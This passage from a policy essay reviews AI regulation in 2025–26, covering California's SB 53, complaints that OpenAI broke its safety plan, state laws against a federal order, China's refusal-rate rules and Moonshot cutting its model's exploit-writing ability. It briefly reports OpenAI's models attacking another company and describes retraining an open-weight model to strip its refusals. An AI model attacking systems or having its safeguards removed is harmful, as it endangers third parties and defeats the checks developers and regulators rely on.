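OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it urged California to strengthen the law (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The request may have been sincere, though Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that stricter rules can also burden a large company's smaller competitors. In November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) were still urging California to make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents, in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment.

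The other main part of SB 53 makes companies' promises enforceable by requiring large developers to publish their own safety plans and keep to them. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking this rule. According to Fortune (2026), the group alleged in February that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model the company rated as a high cybersecurity risk, without the safeguards its plan called for. OpenAI disputed this. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in September the group accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on the danger of losing control of the models.

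California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to the law firm O'Melveny, but hasn't publicly done so over either complaint. Still, outsiders could check OpenAI's behaviour against a written promise with legal force, which they couldn't have done in 2025. But the company writes that promise itself, and SB 53 lets a company weaken its plan as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, warned this year that many of them were quietly retreating from their commitments.

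Legal effects are hard to tell from voluntary ones. Fortune reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra after deciding that the model had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's own plan sets that threshold, and SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow the plan, so the law may have contributed. But OpenAI had also just seen its models attack another company, and might well have paused anyway. Anthropic's six-week training delay was voluntary.

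### Washington against the states

In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and required the commerce department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. Under the order, states with those laws could lose some federal broadband money.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, after negotiations that brought it close to California's law. Illinois has since passed a law too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that all three states' laws rely on transparency, safety plans and incident reports. So if the order was meant to stop states from regulating frontier AI, it has mostly failed so far. The order may have discouraged other states or made these laws milder, but it is hard to know what legislators would have done without it. RAISE doesn't take effect until January 2027, so nobody can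 yet say whether companies will obey it.

### China

Chinese law gives the clearest example of a government changing how AI models behave. A company must pass a security assessment and register before offering a chatbot to the public. Under a technical standard from 2024, developers are to test the model on questions it ought to refuse, many of them political, and make sure that it refuses at least 95% of them. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of a set of harmless questions. In June 2025 the internet regulator said it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign.

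Chinese companies obey these rules, and their chatbots avoid subjects such as the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square. This censorship doesn't make AI safer in the sense that matters here, but it is evidence that a government can impose its aims on an AI industry even when companies compete hard with one another and their models keep improving.

Open weights undo some of the effect. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, released a model called R1 in January 2025, and within a month the American search company Perplexity had retrained a copy to answer the questions DeepSeek had taught it to avoid. Someone could remove a model's refusal to help with cyberattacks in the same way. China's rules also don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public in China, and they say little about loss of control. China has relied mostly on voluntary guidance for those risks.

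### What Moonshot did without being told to

Moonshot went further than any of these laws required when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes the company's "frank account" of measuring the model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws) and deliberately reducing it before releasing the weights. Moonshot announced this in October, before the weights came out, so nobody outside the company could check its figures at first.

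The cut probably made the release less dangerous than it would otherwise have been. But Moonshot also reported gains on many other tests, so the new model could still be more useful to an attacker than the previous one.

If Moonshot's account is right, a developer can remove part of a dangerous ability and still have a leading model. A month later, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model on Raschka's measure. A government could require every developer within its reach to do the same, and to remove more of the ability. Nobody has tried this yet, so we don't know how much a company could remove before customers noticed, or how much it would cost an attacker to train the ability back in.

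### Too weak, or harmful

Many critics think the American laws require too little. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) describes how SB 53 lost safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them. Winshell later found, in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025), that late amendments had also narrowed protection for employees who report dangers. It now mainly covers people whose job is to manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer on another team who finds a problem may not qualify.

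Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* argues that outside auditors should check what frontier developers say, as accountants check a company's books. An auditor could have compared OpenAI's conduct with its safety plan before the release of Astra. Instead, a watchdog group complained afterwards. But accountants have missed some enormous frauds, partly because the companies they inspect pay them, and AI auditors would need protection from the same pressure.

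Critics on the other side think the rules do harm. The December 2025 order argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold back American companies, especially start-ups. SB 53 largely spares start-ups, because most of its duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Still, three or four similar laws with slightly different deadlines do create pointless paperwork. AEI, a think tank, generally favours free markets, but it calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

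The objection that safety rules will make America lose the race with China depends on how much the rules cost. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the necessary tests would cost about $25 million. Training a leading model might cost $25 billion or more, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. It reports that people at AI companies said staff time and delay would bring the figure to about 1%. At 1%, testing is far too cheap to decide the race. The estimate doesn't apply to a pause, and stricter rules could cost much more.

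Export controls draw some of the strongest complaints about harm. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* says the controls might gain time but "are not a grand strategy", and that the United States would do better to attract talented people and invest in research. The controls also give Chinese companies a reason to make do with fewer chips and to buy Chinese ones. SemiAnalysis, which studies the chip industry, reports that Chinese companies have found ways to serve more users with the chips they have. But it also reports that using Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

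Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing compute, also warn that a government that can see and switch off large computers could abuse that power, by spying on companies or by helping its friends and shutting down their rivals. They recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, protecting privacy and reviewing the controls regularly.
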